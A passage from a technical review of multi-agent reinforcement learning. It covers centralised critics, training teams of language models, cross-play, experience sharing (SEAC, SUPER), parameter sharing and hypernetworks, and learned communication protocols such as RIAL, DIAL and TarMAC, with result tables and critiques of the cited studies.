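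When both predators instead chose the best joint action together, which amounts to central control, they caught fast prey 42 per cent sooner on a five-by-five grid with unlimited stamina. Choosing jointly did not help in any setting on an eight-by-eight grid, where the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action. Which kind of training did better on that grid depended on how the program broke ties between equally valued actions. A published advantage for either kind of training may therefore come from such a detail, even if it is statistically significant.

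### Teams of language models

Researchers now use the same methods to train language models to work in teams. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) defines the decentralised version as one in which each model keeps its own context and writes its response from its own prompt, its history and any messages it has received. "Decentralised" here describes only how the models act, so their training can still be centralised.

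When the agents are language models, each action is a whole response, and there are too many possible responses for value-based methods such as QMIX to be practical. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three alternatives using pairs of small models. Two were actor-critic methods, one with a central critic and the other with a separate critic for each model. The third had no critic, so the pair attempted each task four times and each attempt was compared with the average of the four.

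The pairs divided up their tasks. In coding, for example, one model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function that should call it. In each cell below, the first score comes from training with an exact reward and the second from training with a reward model that had learned from comparisons between attempts:

| Task | Central critic | Separate critics | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
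| Summaries | 95.2 / 23.9 | 95.4 / 26.7 | 93.5 / 86.3 |
| Coding | 75.2 / 46.5 | 59.3 / 38.9 | 71.3 / 61.0 |
| Calling software functions | 53.4 / 7.2 | 28.7 / 4.6 | 43.8 / 22.7 |
| Travel plans | 84.3 / 37.5 | 42.8 / 14.6 | 76.2 / 70.5 |

With an exact reward, the central critic was far better than separate critics except on summaries, where one model wrote a short version and the other a detailed one. What the partner writes probably matters less for the quality of these summaries than for that of a program or an itinerary. The central-critic pairs also beat a single PPO-trained model of comparable total size on coding (62.5) and travel plans (73.2), but not on function calling (56.3).

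With a learned reward, both critics performed worse than the method without a critic. Liu and colleagues explain that a critic trained on an inaccurate reward adds its own errors to those of the reward model. This limits the case for central critics, since many real tasks have no exact reward. The reward was learned from comparisons generated by a fixed scoring formula, and human judgements would probably be noisier.

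Central information lowered performance in another test. Liu and colleagues normally compared a pair's attempts with those of a similar pair. When the competing attempts came instead from a model that had all the information, the coding score fell from 61.0 to 20.3. They attribute the drop to this difference in information, because the pair learned from solutions that it could not reproduce with the information each model had.

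### Working with strangers

Agents that train together can adapt to one another so closely that they fail with anyone else. *Cross-play* tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs without further learning. *Self-play*, in this context, means playing with the partners an agent trained with. Suppose each independent run of the common-interest game is equally likely to settle on north or south. Every team scores 10 in self-play, but agents from different runs match half the time and average 5. With ten equally good meeting places instead of two, they would average 1. The pricing algorithms described in the previous section had the same problem when Calvano and colleagues gave them new partners.

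Centralised training does not solve the problem of coordinating with agents from another team, because it uses information from only one team. A central critic helps that team learn its own convention, but provides no information about which convention another team has learned.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called *Other-Play* in 2020. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are label swaps that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. During training, it randomly swaps the labels for one partner, so that agents cannot rely on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. For example, the hunters' game could have a third meeting place, east, where two matching hunters earn only 9. North and south are interchangeable, so under random swaps a hunter that always goes north meets its partner only half the time and earns 5 on average. East has no equivalent to be swapped with,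 so hunters that always go there always meet and earn 9. Other-Play therefore teaches both hunters to go east. They earn 1 less than the best result in self-play, but they can also meet hunters from other Other-Play runs, who go east too.

Other-Play requires its users to know the symmetries in advance. It also cannot help if all the good options are interchangeable, as in the original game of north and south. An Other-Play hunter that meets an ordinary hunter trained to go north still earns nothing.

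It is also possible to train with varied partners, as LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, did. In their environment, two observers spot moving targets and two drones chase them. One group of agents trained with ordinary IPPO and a separate network for each agent. For the other, LeRoy and Kolb rotated in partners that learned by three different algorithms. They then replaced one agent per episode with a stranger trained by a fourth algorithm:

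| Training | Mean reward with familiar partners | Mean reward with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125.06 | 129.38 |
| Rotated partners | 153.38 | 174.52 |

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that IPPO does about as well as rotation, because the difference is small next to standard deviations of 154 and 180. But those standard deviations measure how much rewards vary between episodes, not how uncertain the averages are. With about 110 independent episodes per method, a difference of 45 would pass the usual significance test. The results therefore do not show that the two methods perform equally well. However, rotation took three times as many training steps in total.

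The better evidence for IPPO is that its reward did not fall when an unfamiliar agent joined. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that partners that keep learning already provide some variety, which would make non-stationarity useful here. The test was mild, though, because three of the four agents kept their original policies. Nearby drones also automatically see any target that an observer spots, so the agents have little need for a convention that an unfamiliar agent could break.

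## Sharing experience: exchanged transitions and shared networks

A central critic helps an agent judge its own actions, but it does not let the agent learn from actions that only its team-mates have tried. If one robot learns to deliver a shelf, the others still have to discover how for themselves. Agents can avoid this duplicated effort by exchanging transitions while each trains its own policy, as Tan's hunters did when they replayed one another's successful episodes. They can instead train a single shared network, as the agents in the StarCraft tests of independent PPO did. A single network takes less computation to train, but it makes it harder for agents to take on different roles.

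### Learning from another agent's actions

Sharing experience should help most when rewards are rare. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two agents that must reach a goal simultaneously. They may wander for a long time before this happens by chance. When it does, each agent could learn from both routes to the goal instead of only its own.

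In their algorithm, SEAC, every agent has its own actor and critic. Agent i updates its actor by minimising

$$L_i=-\log\pi_i(a^i|o^i)\,\delta_i^i\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{\pi_i(a^k|o^k)}{\pi_k(a^k|o^k)}\,\log\pi_i(a^k|o^k)\,\delta_i^k$$

$$\delta_i^k=r^k+\gamma V_i(o'^k)-V_i(o^k)$$

where o, a, r and o′ are the observation, action, reward and next observation from one transition, and the superscript shows which agent recorded it. The term before the sum is the ordinary actor-critic loss for the agent's own step. The sum adds the steps that the other agents took, which agent i judges with its own critic V_i. The fraction is an importance weight, needed because agent k's policy chose the action. The critic's loss includes the other agents' transitions with the same weights.

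For example, suppose robot 2 picked up a shelf in a situation where it had a 0.2 probability of doing so, and robot 1 would have had a 0.3 probability. The weight is then 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If the result was better than robot 1's critic predicted, robot 1 becomes more likely to pick up the shelf in that situation, even if it has never done so itself.

The factor λ sets how much the other agents' experience counts. At λ = 0 the agents learn separately. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1 and found that a wide range of values worked about as well.

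### The partners behind the data

SEAC's weights correct for the fact that another agent chose the action, but not for the fact that this agent had different partners. Suppose two hunters earn a reward of 1 only if they grab the prey together. Hunter 1 grabs with probability 0.9 and hunter 2 with probability 0.2:

| Source of the transitions | Partner at the time | Average reward for grabbing |
|---|---|---|
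| Hunter 1 | Hunter 2 | 0.2 |
| Hunter 2 | Hunter 1 | 0.9 |

When hunter 1 learns from hunter 2's grabs, each grab has a weight of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which corrects for how rarely hunter 2 grabs. But the average reward in those transitions is still 0.9, while hunter 1's own grabs earn only 0.2 on average. Hunter 1 therefore overestimates the value of grabbing with its actual partner.

A further weight for the partner's action, like the one Foerster and colleagues gave old transitions in a replay buffer, would lower the average to 0.2. SEAC's derivation avoids this weight by assuming that each agent's reward depends only on its own action, with the other agents treated as part of the environment. This assumption is false wherever agents must act together, as in some of the tasks Christianos and colleagues used.

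The error is small if the agents' policies are similar, because both weights are then close to 1. In the experiments, most of SEAC's weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. In a larger team, the mismatch also involves only one partner, because agents i and k have the same partners except for each other.

### What SEAC gained

Christianos and colleagues compared SEAC with separate actor-critic learners and with a single network that all agents trained and used. One of the tasks was a simulated warehouse in which robots bring requested shelves to a goal and then have to put them back in an empty place. Each robot sees only the three-by-three square around it and receives a reward of 1 per delivery. The table shows averages over five training runs:

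| Task | SEAC | Separate learning | One shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger warehouse, four robots (deliveries in 500 steps) | 23.96 | 13.75 | 9.53 |
| Smaller warehouse, four robots (deliveries in 500 steps) | 45.11 | 40.10 | 36.79 |
| Foraging on a large grid, three agents (fraction of food collected) | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Foraging that always takes both agents (fraction of food collected) | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
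| Three predators chasing one prey (return) | 1.93 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The three methods performed about equally well on the easiest foraging task, which required little exploration. SEAC's advantage grew as rewards became rarer, up to a point. In a StarCraft battle that gave a reward only at the end, SEAC's agents learned to run away instead of winning.

SEAC also gets more training data from each step. With four robots, each learns from four transitions per step instead of one, and SEAC's returns in the warehouse began to rise after roughly a quarter as many steps as with separate learning. SEAC also beat the single network, even though that network also trained on all the agents' transitions. Christianos and colleagues attribute this difference to SEAC's agents being free to develop different policies.

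"Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" suggests that SEAC also ended ahead of separate learning because agents that share experience improve at similar rates. In the warehouse, a robot that learns early can make all the deliveries itself, leaving the others with few chances to earn a reward. In the foraging game, an agent that is ahead of its partners turns to food it can collect alone. A predator that has learned to approach the prey gains nothing if the others still move at random.

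A comparison of the best and worst robots in the larger warehouse fits this explanation, because separate learners improved at different rates and the slowest ended with the lowest return. The explanation remains a conjecture, as Christianos and colleagues call it, because no experiment equalised the agents' progress without also sharing their experience.

### Sending only the surprising transitions

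SEAC shares every transition, but Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that Q-learners do better if they share only a few. In their method, SUPER, each agent has its own deep Q-network and replay buffer. For each new transition, the agent measures its prediction error, the size of the difference between the new and old estimates in the Q-learning update.

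In the version that worked best, the agent compares this error with the errors of its last 1,500 transitions. To share 10 per cent, it sends the new transition if the error is at least as large as the 150th largest of these. The other agents add the transition to their own buffers and train as usual. They don't need importance weights, because Q-learning is off-policy.

The main test was *Pursuit*, in which eight pursuers chase 30 randomly moving targets on a 16-by-16 grid. At least two pursuers must surround a target to catch it, and each of them gets a reward of 5. After 800,000 steps, the pursuers' total return was 181.4 when they learned separately and 454.5 with SUPER. SUPER also helped in two team games in which only one side shared experience. In one of them, the hunted agents' return rose from −719.8 to −506.3.

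In Pursuit, sharing worked best when agents selected between 1 and 10 per cent of their transitions to share. Sharing all of them, which amounts to using one common replay buffer, gave slightly worse final results than sharing none. Sharing a small random sample did not help much either, so the benefit depended on which transitions were shared as well as how many.

Sharing every transition can backfire, perhaps because other agents' transitions displace the agent's own in training batches of fixed size. With eight pursuers, seven-eighths of each buffer comes from other agents if they share everything, compared with about 41 per cent if they share a tenth of their transitions and 7 per cent if they share a hundredth. Those transitions also come from agents with slightly different partners, as in SEAC.

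SUPER uses the sender's prediction error as a guide to what the receiver could learn. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call this a heuristic and do not expect it to work when agents' situations are very different. They suggest using the receiver's error instead, but then either the receiver would need to see the transition first or the sender would have to predict that error.

In Pursuit, SEAC performed well below even separate Q-learners after 800,000 steps and needed about eight million steps to catch up. This is weak evidence against SEAC's way of sharing. SEAC is an actor-critic method, and the comparison did not include actor-critic learners that share nothing, so the slow progress may have come from the underlying algorithm.

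### Why sharing did less for Q-learning in the SEAC study

Christianos and colleagues also tried sharing experience between Q-learners and saw less benefit than with SEAC. An important reason is that they kept the amount of training data the same. Suppose four agents each train on batches of 32 transitions. With sharing, each agent draws eight transitions from each of the four buffers instead of all 32 from its own, so its data is more varied but there is no more of it. A SEAC agent trains on its own transitions plus everyone else's. The Q-learners' results also varied much more between runs, which made any benefit harder to detect.

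Gerstgrasser and colleagues overstate the result when they report that this experiment showed no improvement, which they suspect was due to indiscriminate sharing. In the warehouse, sharing made the Q-learners' returns more consistent but barely changed the average. In the foraging task, it raised the average considerably, and at its best the method exceeded SEAC. Indiscriminate sharing between Q-learners can therefore work, though less reliably than selective sharing did in Pursuit.

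### Asking for what is missing

The receiver can also choose what to share. In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) tested this with deep Q-learners that balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. Each agent had its own cart, so the agents could affect one another only through the shared data.

In *focused* sharing, an agent divides possible situations into cells and counts how many transitions it has for each cell and action. After every episode, it asks for transitions from cells where it has ten or fewer, and its partner sends up to 128. *Prioritised* learners train more often on transitions with large prediction errors. The table shows how many episodes an agent needed to master the task, averaged over 100 results.

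| Learner | Alone | Two agents, unfocused sharing | Two agents, focused sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 318 | 318 (random selection) | 154 |
| Prioritised | 300 | 460 (largest errors more likely) | 207 |

Random sharing had no effect, while focused sharing cut the number of episodes each agent needed by 51 per cent, to 154. Together, the two agents still played 308 episodes, almost as many as one agent needs alone. Focused sharing therefore halved the learning time but only slightly reduced the total experience required.

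Favouring transitions with large errors, which worked well in SUPER, slowed learning here, and agents failed to master the task within 1,000 episodes in 26 of the 100 results. Souza and colleagues suspect that the steady supply of new transitions, all of which start with the highest priority, kept the agents from replaying older ones. The number of transitions shared at once may also have contributed. An episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends as soon as the pole falls, so a batch of 128 can easily outnumber the transitions an unskilled agent has just collected itself.

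Adding agents beyond two brought little benefit. With focused sharing, the median number of episodes fell from 254 for one agent to 111 for two and 99 for four, then rose to 123 for ten. Souza and colleagues limited how much each partner could send but not the total an agent received, so agents in larger groups again received more data from others.

### How much pooled experience is worth

*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (Tuynman and Ortner, 2022) presents a theorem about the regret of N agents in the same environment. The agents do not interfere with one another, since each affects only its own next state, and they may have different reward functions. An agent's regret is the reward its optimal policy would have earned over T steps minus the reward the agent earned.

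The agents pool their counts of which action led to which state. From these counts, each agent works out which transition probabilities are still plausible, and then acts as though the most favourable of them were true. This leads it to explore whatever it knows little about. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average regret per agent is at most

$$\frac{D\,S\,\sqrt{A\,T}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

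where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the expected time to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. If the agents have different rewards, this form of the bound requires N to be less than D√S.

With four agents, sharing halves this bound. Four agents that share for T steps then have the same per-step guarantee as one agent that has learned alone for 4T steps. A shared transition is therefore as useful as one of the agent's own, which agrees with Whitehead's 1/n result for agents that pool experience. The guarantee is for the worst case and does not cover agents whose actions affect one another. It also applies to the group as a whole, and one agent may explore parts of the environment that are useless for another agent's task.

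### What agents must have in common

Another agent's transition is useful only if the receiver can interpret it. SUPER requires what Gerstgrasser and colleagues call an *anonymous* game, in which all agents have the same possible observations and actions, and the environment reacts to each in the same way. In two-player Space Invaders, for instance, each player has a fixed colour, so a transition from one player's position would confuse an agent that has only controlled the other. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added a coloured bar to show which player the agent controlled, and randomly swapped the players between episodes. Both agents then learned to play in either position.

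Rewards have to match as well. If one robot earns a reward for delivering red shelves and another for delivering blue ones, the second robot's records will teach the first to deliver the wrong shelves. SEAC's derivation assumes that if two agents trade places, their rewards trade places too, though their reward functions need not be identical. Tuynman and Ortner avoid the problem by having agents with different rewards share only what they learn about transitions.

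Agents that share experience can still learn different policies. In Pursuit, they do best when they approach a target from different sides, and a record of one pursuer's approach can help another learn to approach from elsewhere. Their roles only need to be similar enough for one agent to learn from what works for another.

### When one network cannot fill two roles

*Parameter sharing* goes further and trains one network on all the agents' experience. Take two agents that see the same thing and earn 1 if they choose different actions, and 0 otherwise. If both use a policy that picks the first action with probability p, the chance that they differ is

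$$2p(1-p)\le\tfrac12$$

The best shared policy picks each of the two actions with equal probability and succeeds half the time. Two separate policies can succeed every time if one agent always picks the first action and the other always picks the second.

The loss from sharing a single policy can grow quickly with team size. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an even number of agents, n, that choose between two actions and earn a reward only if one fixed half all choose the same action and the remaining agents all choose the other. A shared policy then earns at most 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, which is 1/8 for four agents and 1/512 for ten. The example is deliberately strict. If any equal split counted as a success, ten agents choosing each action with equal probability would succeed about a quarter of the time.

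These limits apply only to agents that see the same thing. Agents that share a network follow the same rule for responding to observations, but two soldiers on different parts of a battlefield observe different things and so can act differently.

Sharing is an advantage if the agents need to match. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, trained agents in two games, one that rewards different actions and one that rewards identical ones. The agents could see everyone's previous actions, and each episode lasted ten steps. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs; a *labelled* network also receives the number of the agent it is acting for:

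| Game | Agents | Separate networks | One network | One labelled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act differently | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Act differently | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Act identically | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Act identically | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Sixteen separate learners rarely settled on a common action. When they share a single network, they don't need to agree on a convention, because they all take the action the network has learned for a given situation.

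### Why labels are not enough

In principle, labelling each observation with the agent's number removes the restriction. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a single labelled policy can represent any set of separate policies. With the labels, no two agents have the same input, so the policy can treat "agent 1 sees an empty corridor" and "agent 2 sees an empty corridor" as unrelated cases. If the agents' observations differ in length, one can pad the shorter ones with zeros. If the agents have different numbers of actions, the network can have enough outputs for the agent with the most, and the others ignore the extra outputs.

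This proof shows that a suitable policy exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In the two-agent game, the labelled network could have scored as well as separate networks, but it reached only 0.64. Tessera and colleagues attribute much of the problem to conflicting gradients. If two agents see the same thing but need to act in opposite ways, their updates push many of the same weights in opposite directions. The label has little influence at first because, in the usual design, it only adds an agent-specific constant to each unit in the first layer, and the agents share all other weights.

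To test this explanation, they trained a network that received only the label and ignored the observation. In the game of acting differently, it did better than the network that received both. With the label alone, the agents' gradients were nearly perpendicular, so one agent's update hardly affected another's, whereas with both inputs the gradients pointed in partly opposite directions. The result suggests that the trouble comes from how the network combines the two inputs, although most tasks can't be solved by ignoring observations.

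A larger network does not necessarily help. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) used a task in which each agent has a colour it cannot see and must move to the landmark of that colour. With three or more colours, a labelled network did much worse than separate networks. It still failed when they increased its size in proportion to the number of colours, so lack of capacity was not the main problem.

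### Sharing within groups

Christianos and colleagues address this problem with *selective parameter sharing*, which gives each group of similar agents one network. To find the groups, the method first has the agents act at random. A model then learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward from its current observation, its action and a short code for that agent. The code can represent only how agents differ, so agents with the same kind of sensors and rewards end up with similar codes. A clustering algorithm groups the codes before reinforcement learning begins.

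The table shows the highest average return that each method reached during training. Returns in the landmark task are negative, and closer to zero is better:

| Task | Separate networks | One network | One labelled network | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 30 agents of 5 types | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Landmarks, 200 agents of 4 types | not feasible | −6,825 | −4,086 | −2,523 |
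| Warehouse, 16 robots of 2 types | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.30 | 32.27 |
| StarCraft, 10 units of 3 types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

Separate networks did nearly as well as grouped ones in the smaller landmark task, where frequent rewards reflect how close each agent is to its goal. In the warehouse, where rewards are rare, separate networks learned almost nothing. When a group shares a network, all its members can learn from one member's delivery. In StarCraft, grouping had only a slight lead over labels, well within the variation between runs, even though the team included a medic that had to heal its team-mates instead of attacking.

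Using too many groups did little harm, but using too few lowered returns. The method cannot distinguish agents that have the same sensors and rewards but need different roles. It would put the two agents from the coin-toss example in one group and so give them the policy that fails. Christianos and colleagues suggest regrouping agents once their behaviour has started to diverge. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops this idea with a method that periodically measures how much the agents differ and changes which of them share a network.

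Grouping matters even more if the agents' actions have different meanings. If output 3 makes one robot lift and another brake, padding makes the network the right size but does not make their experience compatible. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a shared policy can also become exponentially worse as the team grows if it does not distinguish such actions.

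### Sharing part of a network

Some methods avoid fixed groups by giving each agent a slightly different version of a common network. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, assign each type of agent to its own region of the network without adding trainable parameters. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removes different connections for different agents.

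HyperMARL uses a second network, a *hypernetwork*, to generate each agent's weights. In its simplest form, agent i's weights are

$$\theta_i = w_i + b$$

where every agent's experience trains b, but only agent i's experience trains w_i. The agents can thus learn common skills through b and keep their differences in w_i. This version stores n + 1 sets of weights for n agents, so it saves no memory compared with separate networks. A more elaborate version generates the weights from a short learned code for each agent.

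Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. Its returns were competitive with those of six other methods, and its agents behaved about as differently from one another as agents with separate networks. Its gradients were less noisy than those of a labelled network. Performance fell when the researchers removed the separation between the agent's identity and its observations, which supports their explanation of why labels fail.

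Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) designed *Prism* to provide the same flexibility with fewer resources. Singular value decomposition splits each layer's weights into a set of directions and the singular values, which set the strength of each direction. All agents share the directions, and each learns its own mask over the singular values. A layer that connects 128 units to 128 others has 16,384 weights but only 128 singular values, so an additional agent needs few new parameters. Kim and colleagues report that Prism performs about as well as other methods with fewer resources, both for teams of similar agents and for robot bodies whose parts have different functions.

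### Shared models with different roles

The same choice arises for teams of language models, whose networks are much larger. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) is a training system in which all roles can share one model, related roles can share one, or each role can have its own. Separate models encourage specialisation but take more memory and computation. A compromise that uses less of both is to give each agent its own *adapter*, a small set of trainable weights added to a large model that otherwise stays fixed. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) does this so that agents with a common base model can learn to act differently. All agents receive the same team reward, but each adapter is trained only on its own agent's decisions.

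Zeng, Wu and colleagues (*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, 2026) compared one adapter shared by all roles with a separate adapter for each role, on mathematics and programming problems. In one arrangement, three "voters" solve a problem independently and an "aggregator" produces the final answer. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this team solved 31.2 per cent of the mathematics problems before training, 46.5 per cent after training with a shared adapter and 50.9 per cent after training with separate adapters.

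The common adapter learned more slowly mainly because of how the training method weights outputs, rather than because of conflict between the roles. The method averages the loss over the tokens (pieces of text) in each output, so a short output counts as much as a long one. If the aggregator writes 50 tokens and a voter writes 5,000, each of the aggregator's tokens has 100 times the weight. The aggregator therefore influenced the common adapter disproportionately, and the voters' skills developed slowly. When Zeng and colleagues corrected this imbalance, the common adapter learned as fast as separate ones and reached the same peak.

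With separate adapters, accuracy sometimes fell after its peak because the three voters shared an adapter that took three update steps for each step of the aggregator's adapter. Combining the three steps into one delayed the decline. Accuracy with the corrected common adapter eventually declined too. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between the two arrangements are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues treat gaps below about two points as ties.

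Specialisation helped most in a team with complementary roles, where a generator proposes a solution and an evaluator either accepts it or sends it back. With separate adapters, the evaluator learned to return unfinished solutions, and the generator learned to complete them on the next attempt. On the same mathematics problems, this team reached 57.6 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for a single model trained alone. Much of the advantage came from the team being able to write more, since raising the single model's answer limit closed most of the gap for the larger models.

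## Communication: when messages help agents coordinate

Agents that share transitions or a network learn faster, but when they act, each still sees only its own surroundings and has to guess what its partners will do. Messages can help with both problems. An agent can tell its partners about something they cannot see, as Tan's hunters did when they reported prey to each other, or tell them what it is about to do.

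### What an announcement is worth

Take the game in which two hunters earn 10 if they go to the same side and 0 otherwise. Suppose hunter 1 picks a side at random and truthfully announces it. If hunter 2 follows the announcement with probability f and otherwise picks at random, their average reward is

$$10f+5(1-f)=5+5f$$

The announcement doesn't help if f is 0, even if it is truthful. If hunter 2 has learned to go south whenever it hears the signal for north, and north whenever it hears the signal for south, the average falls to 0. The hunters could also agree to always go north, and then they would need no messages.

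Hunter 2 also needs a reason to believe the announcement. In the game where each hunter prefers its own side, "I am going north" is credible. If hunter 2 believes it and goes north, hunter 1 earns 10 by going north too and 0 by going south. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter that plans to hunt hare earns 3 if its partner hunts the stag and 2 if its partner also hunts hare. It therefore gains by announcing "stag" whatever it plans to do, so the announcement reveals nothing about its plan. A hunter has even less reason to believe a prey that announces its escape route.

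Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are not binding and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1982 result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that such messages carry less information the further the agents' interests diverge. They also cite several experiments in which self-interested learners failed to use a cheap-talk channel.

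### Robots with ready-made messages

Communication is easiest to use if a designer decides what the messages mean. Matarić (1997) did this with two six-legged robots that had to push a box towards a light. The box was too large for one robot to deliver alone. Each robot could sense the light and whether it was touching the box, but not the other robot or the angle of the box. The robots pooled their readings over the radio, which gave them information about two points along the box. They took turns choosing an action for both of them, so each was in effect a central learner half the time. Both robots learned the intended policy in over 85 per cent of trials, after 7.3 minutes on average.

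In a second experiment, four robots collected pucks. A robot earns nothing directly by giving way to another or by reporting where the pucks are, so an independent learner has no incentive to do either. Matarić therefore had the robots broadcast their behaviour and rewards by radio to others nearby. When a robot gave way and the other reached its goal, both received the reward. In over 90 per cent of trials, all four robots learned to give way and report pucks, within 20 to 25 minutes on average.

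Radio messages can get lost or corrupted, so the robots sent each message several times and ignored most of the corrupted ones. Messages that still got lost only slowed learning. Matarić gives no success rate for box-pushing robots without radios, so the experiment shows that the method worked but not how much the messages contributed.

### Why speaker and listener must learn together

Agents that have to invent their own messages face a harder problem. Suppose a speaker sees whether the prey is north or south and sends a 0 or a 1. A listener, who cannot see the prey, then picks a side, and both earn 1 if it picks correctly. The speaker sends 1 with probability ½ + x if the prey is north and ½ − x if it is south. The listener goes north with probability ½ + y after a 1 and ½ − y after a 0. If the prey is equally likely to be on either side, their chance of success is

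$$\tfrac12+2xy$$

The speaker's gradient is 2y and the listener's is 2x. If the listener ignores the messages, y is 0 and nothing the speaker does affects the reward. If the messages are random, x is 0 and the listener gains nothing by paying attention. Agents that start near x = y = 0 therefore learn very slowly at first. Once x and y happen to have the same sign, each agent's progress speeds up the other's. They end at x = y = ½ or x = y = −½. The listener is always right under both conventions, but each symbol means the opposite in one of what it means in the other.

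### RIAL and DIAL

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of learning such a code. In *reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL), sending a message is just another action. Each agent's recurrent Q-network estimates one set of values for ordinary actions and another for messages, and learns both from reward. The agents don't use a replay buffer because it would train them on outdated messages.

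*Differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL) uses centralised training to give the speaker more direct feedback:

1. The speaker's network outputs a real number, which goes straight into the listener's network.
2. The listener estimates its Q-values and computes its prediction error as usual.
3. The gradient of that error passes back through the message into the speaker's network. It indicates whether a higher or lower number would have reduced the listener's error.
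4. After training, the speaker rounds its output to a 0 or a 1, and the agents no longer exchange gradients.

A RIAL speaker learns only how much reward followed the message it chose. Foerster and colleagues give an example where this can be too little. Two agents each see a random bit, and the second agent's correct action depends on both bits. A correct action earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Until the second agent uses the first agent's messages, every message earns 0 on average, so these rewards give no basis for choosing between messages. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the second agent saw and did, so the good and bad cases need not cancel out.

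Rounding could destroy a code learned with real numbers. If the speaker used 0.6 for one meaning and 0.9 for another, both would become 1. DIAL therefore adds random noise to the speaker's output m during training and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat m=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\text{noise})}}$$

Noise blurs values in the middle of this range but barely changes those near the ends, so the speaker learns to send values near the ends. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential for successful training.

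### The prisoners and the switch

Their first test was based on a riddle. Each day, a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch, which the prisoner may turn on or off. The prisoners can communicate only through this switch, which carries one bit. The prisoner in the room may also announce that everyone has now visited it. The team earns 1 if the announcement is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 if nobody makes one in time.

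With three prisoners and six days, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without parameter sharing, and did much better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL with a shared network learned fastest. Its agents used the switch to show whether one or two prisoners had visited so far. They needed no signal for three, because the third prisoner to visit ends the game.

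With four prisoners and ten days, each agent has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies. DIAL with a shared network again did best. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a shared one, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents without a switch. Sharing a network and using the listener's gradients therefore each made a code easier to learn.

An earlier version of the experiment shows the slow start that the two-agent model predicts. In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), agents with a working switch began to clearly outperform agents with a disabled switch only after about 3,500 episodes.

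The gap between DIAL and RIAL was larger when each agent had to identify a handwritten digit that only its partner could see. The agents exchanged one bit per step and were rewarded only at the end. Each received four bits before its final guess, enough to distinguish 16 possibilities. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL agents failed to learn.

### Whose messages to use, and when to send them

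In larger teams, an agent may receive many messages that are irrelevant to it. In TarMAC, which Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, designed for this problem, each message has two parts: the content and a *signature* k, a list of numbers that indicates whom the content is for. The receiver produces a *query* q, a list of the same length d, and gives message i the weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{\,q\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}$$

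With d = 16, two messages whose signatures score 8 and 0 against the query get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The receiver sums the messages' contents using these weights. The agents learn signatures and queries from the task's reward alone.

Das and colleagues tested this with up to 20 simulated cars that cross four connected junctions and see only the squares next to them:

| Communication | Success rate (%) |
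|---|---|
| None | 74.1 |
| Average of all messages | 78.9 |
| Targeted, one round per step | 84.6 |
| Targeted, two rounds per step | 97.1 |

The second round brought the largest improvement. Message length mattered much less, and messages of a single number worked almost as well as messages of 64. Targeting also helped little if everyone needed the same information. When four agents were all looking for something red, targeted and averaged messages both gave 89.5 per cent success.

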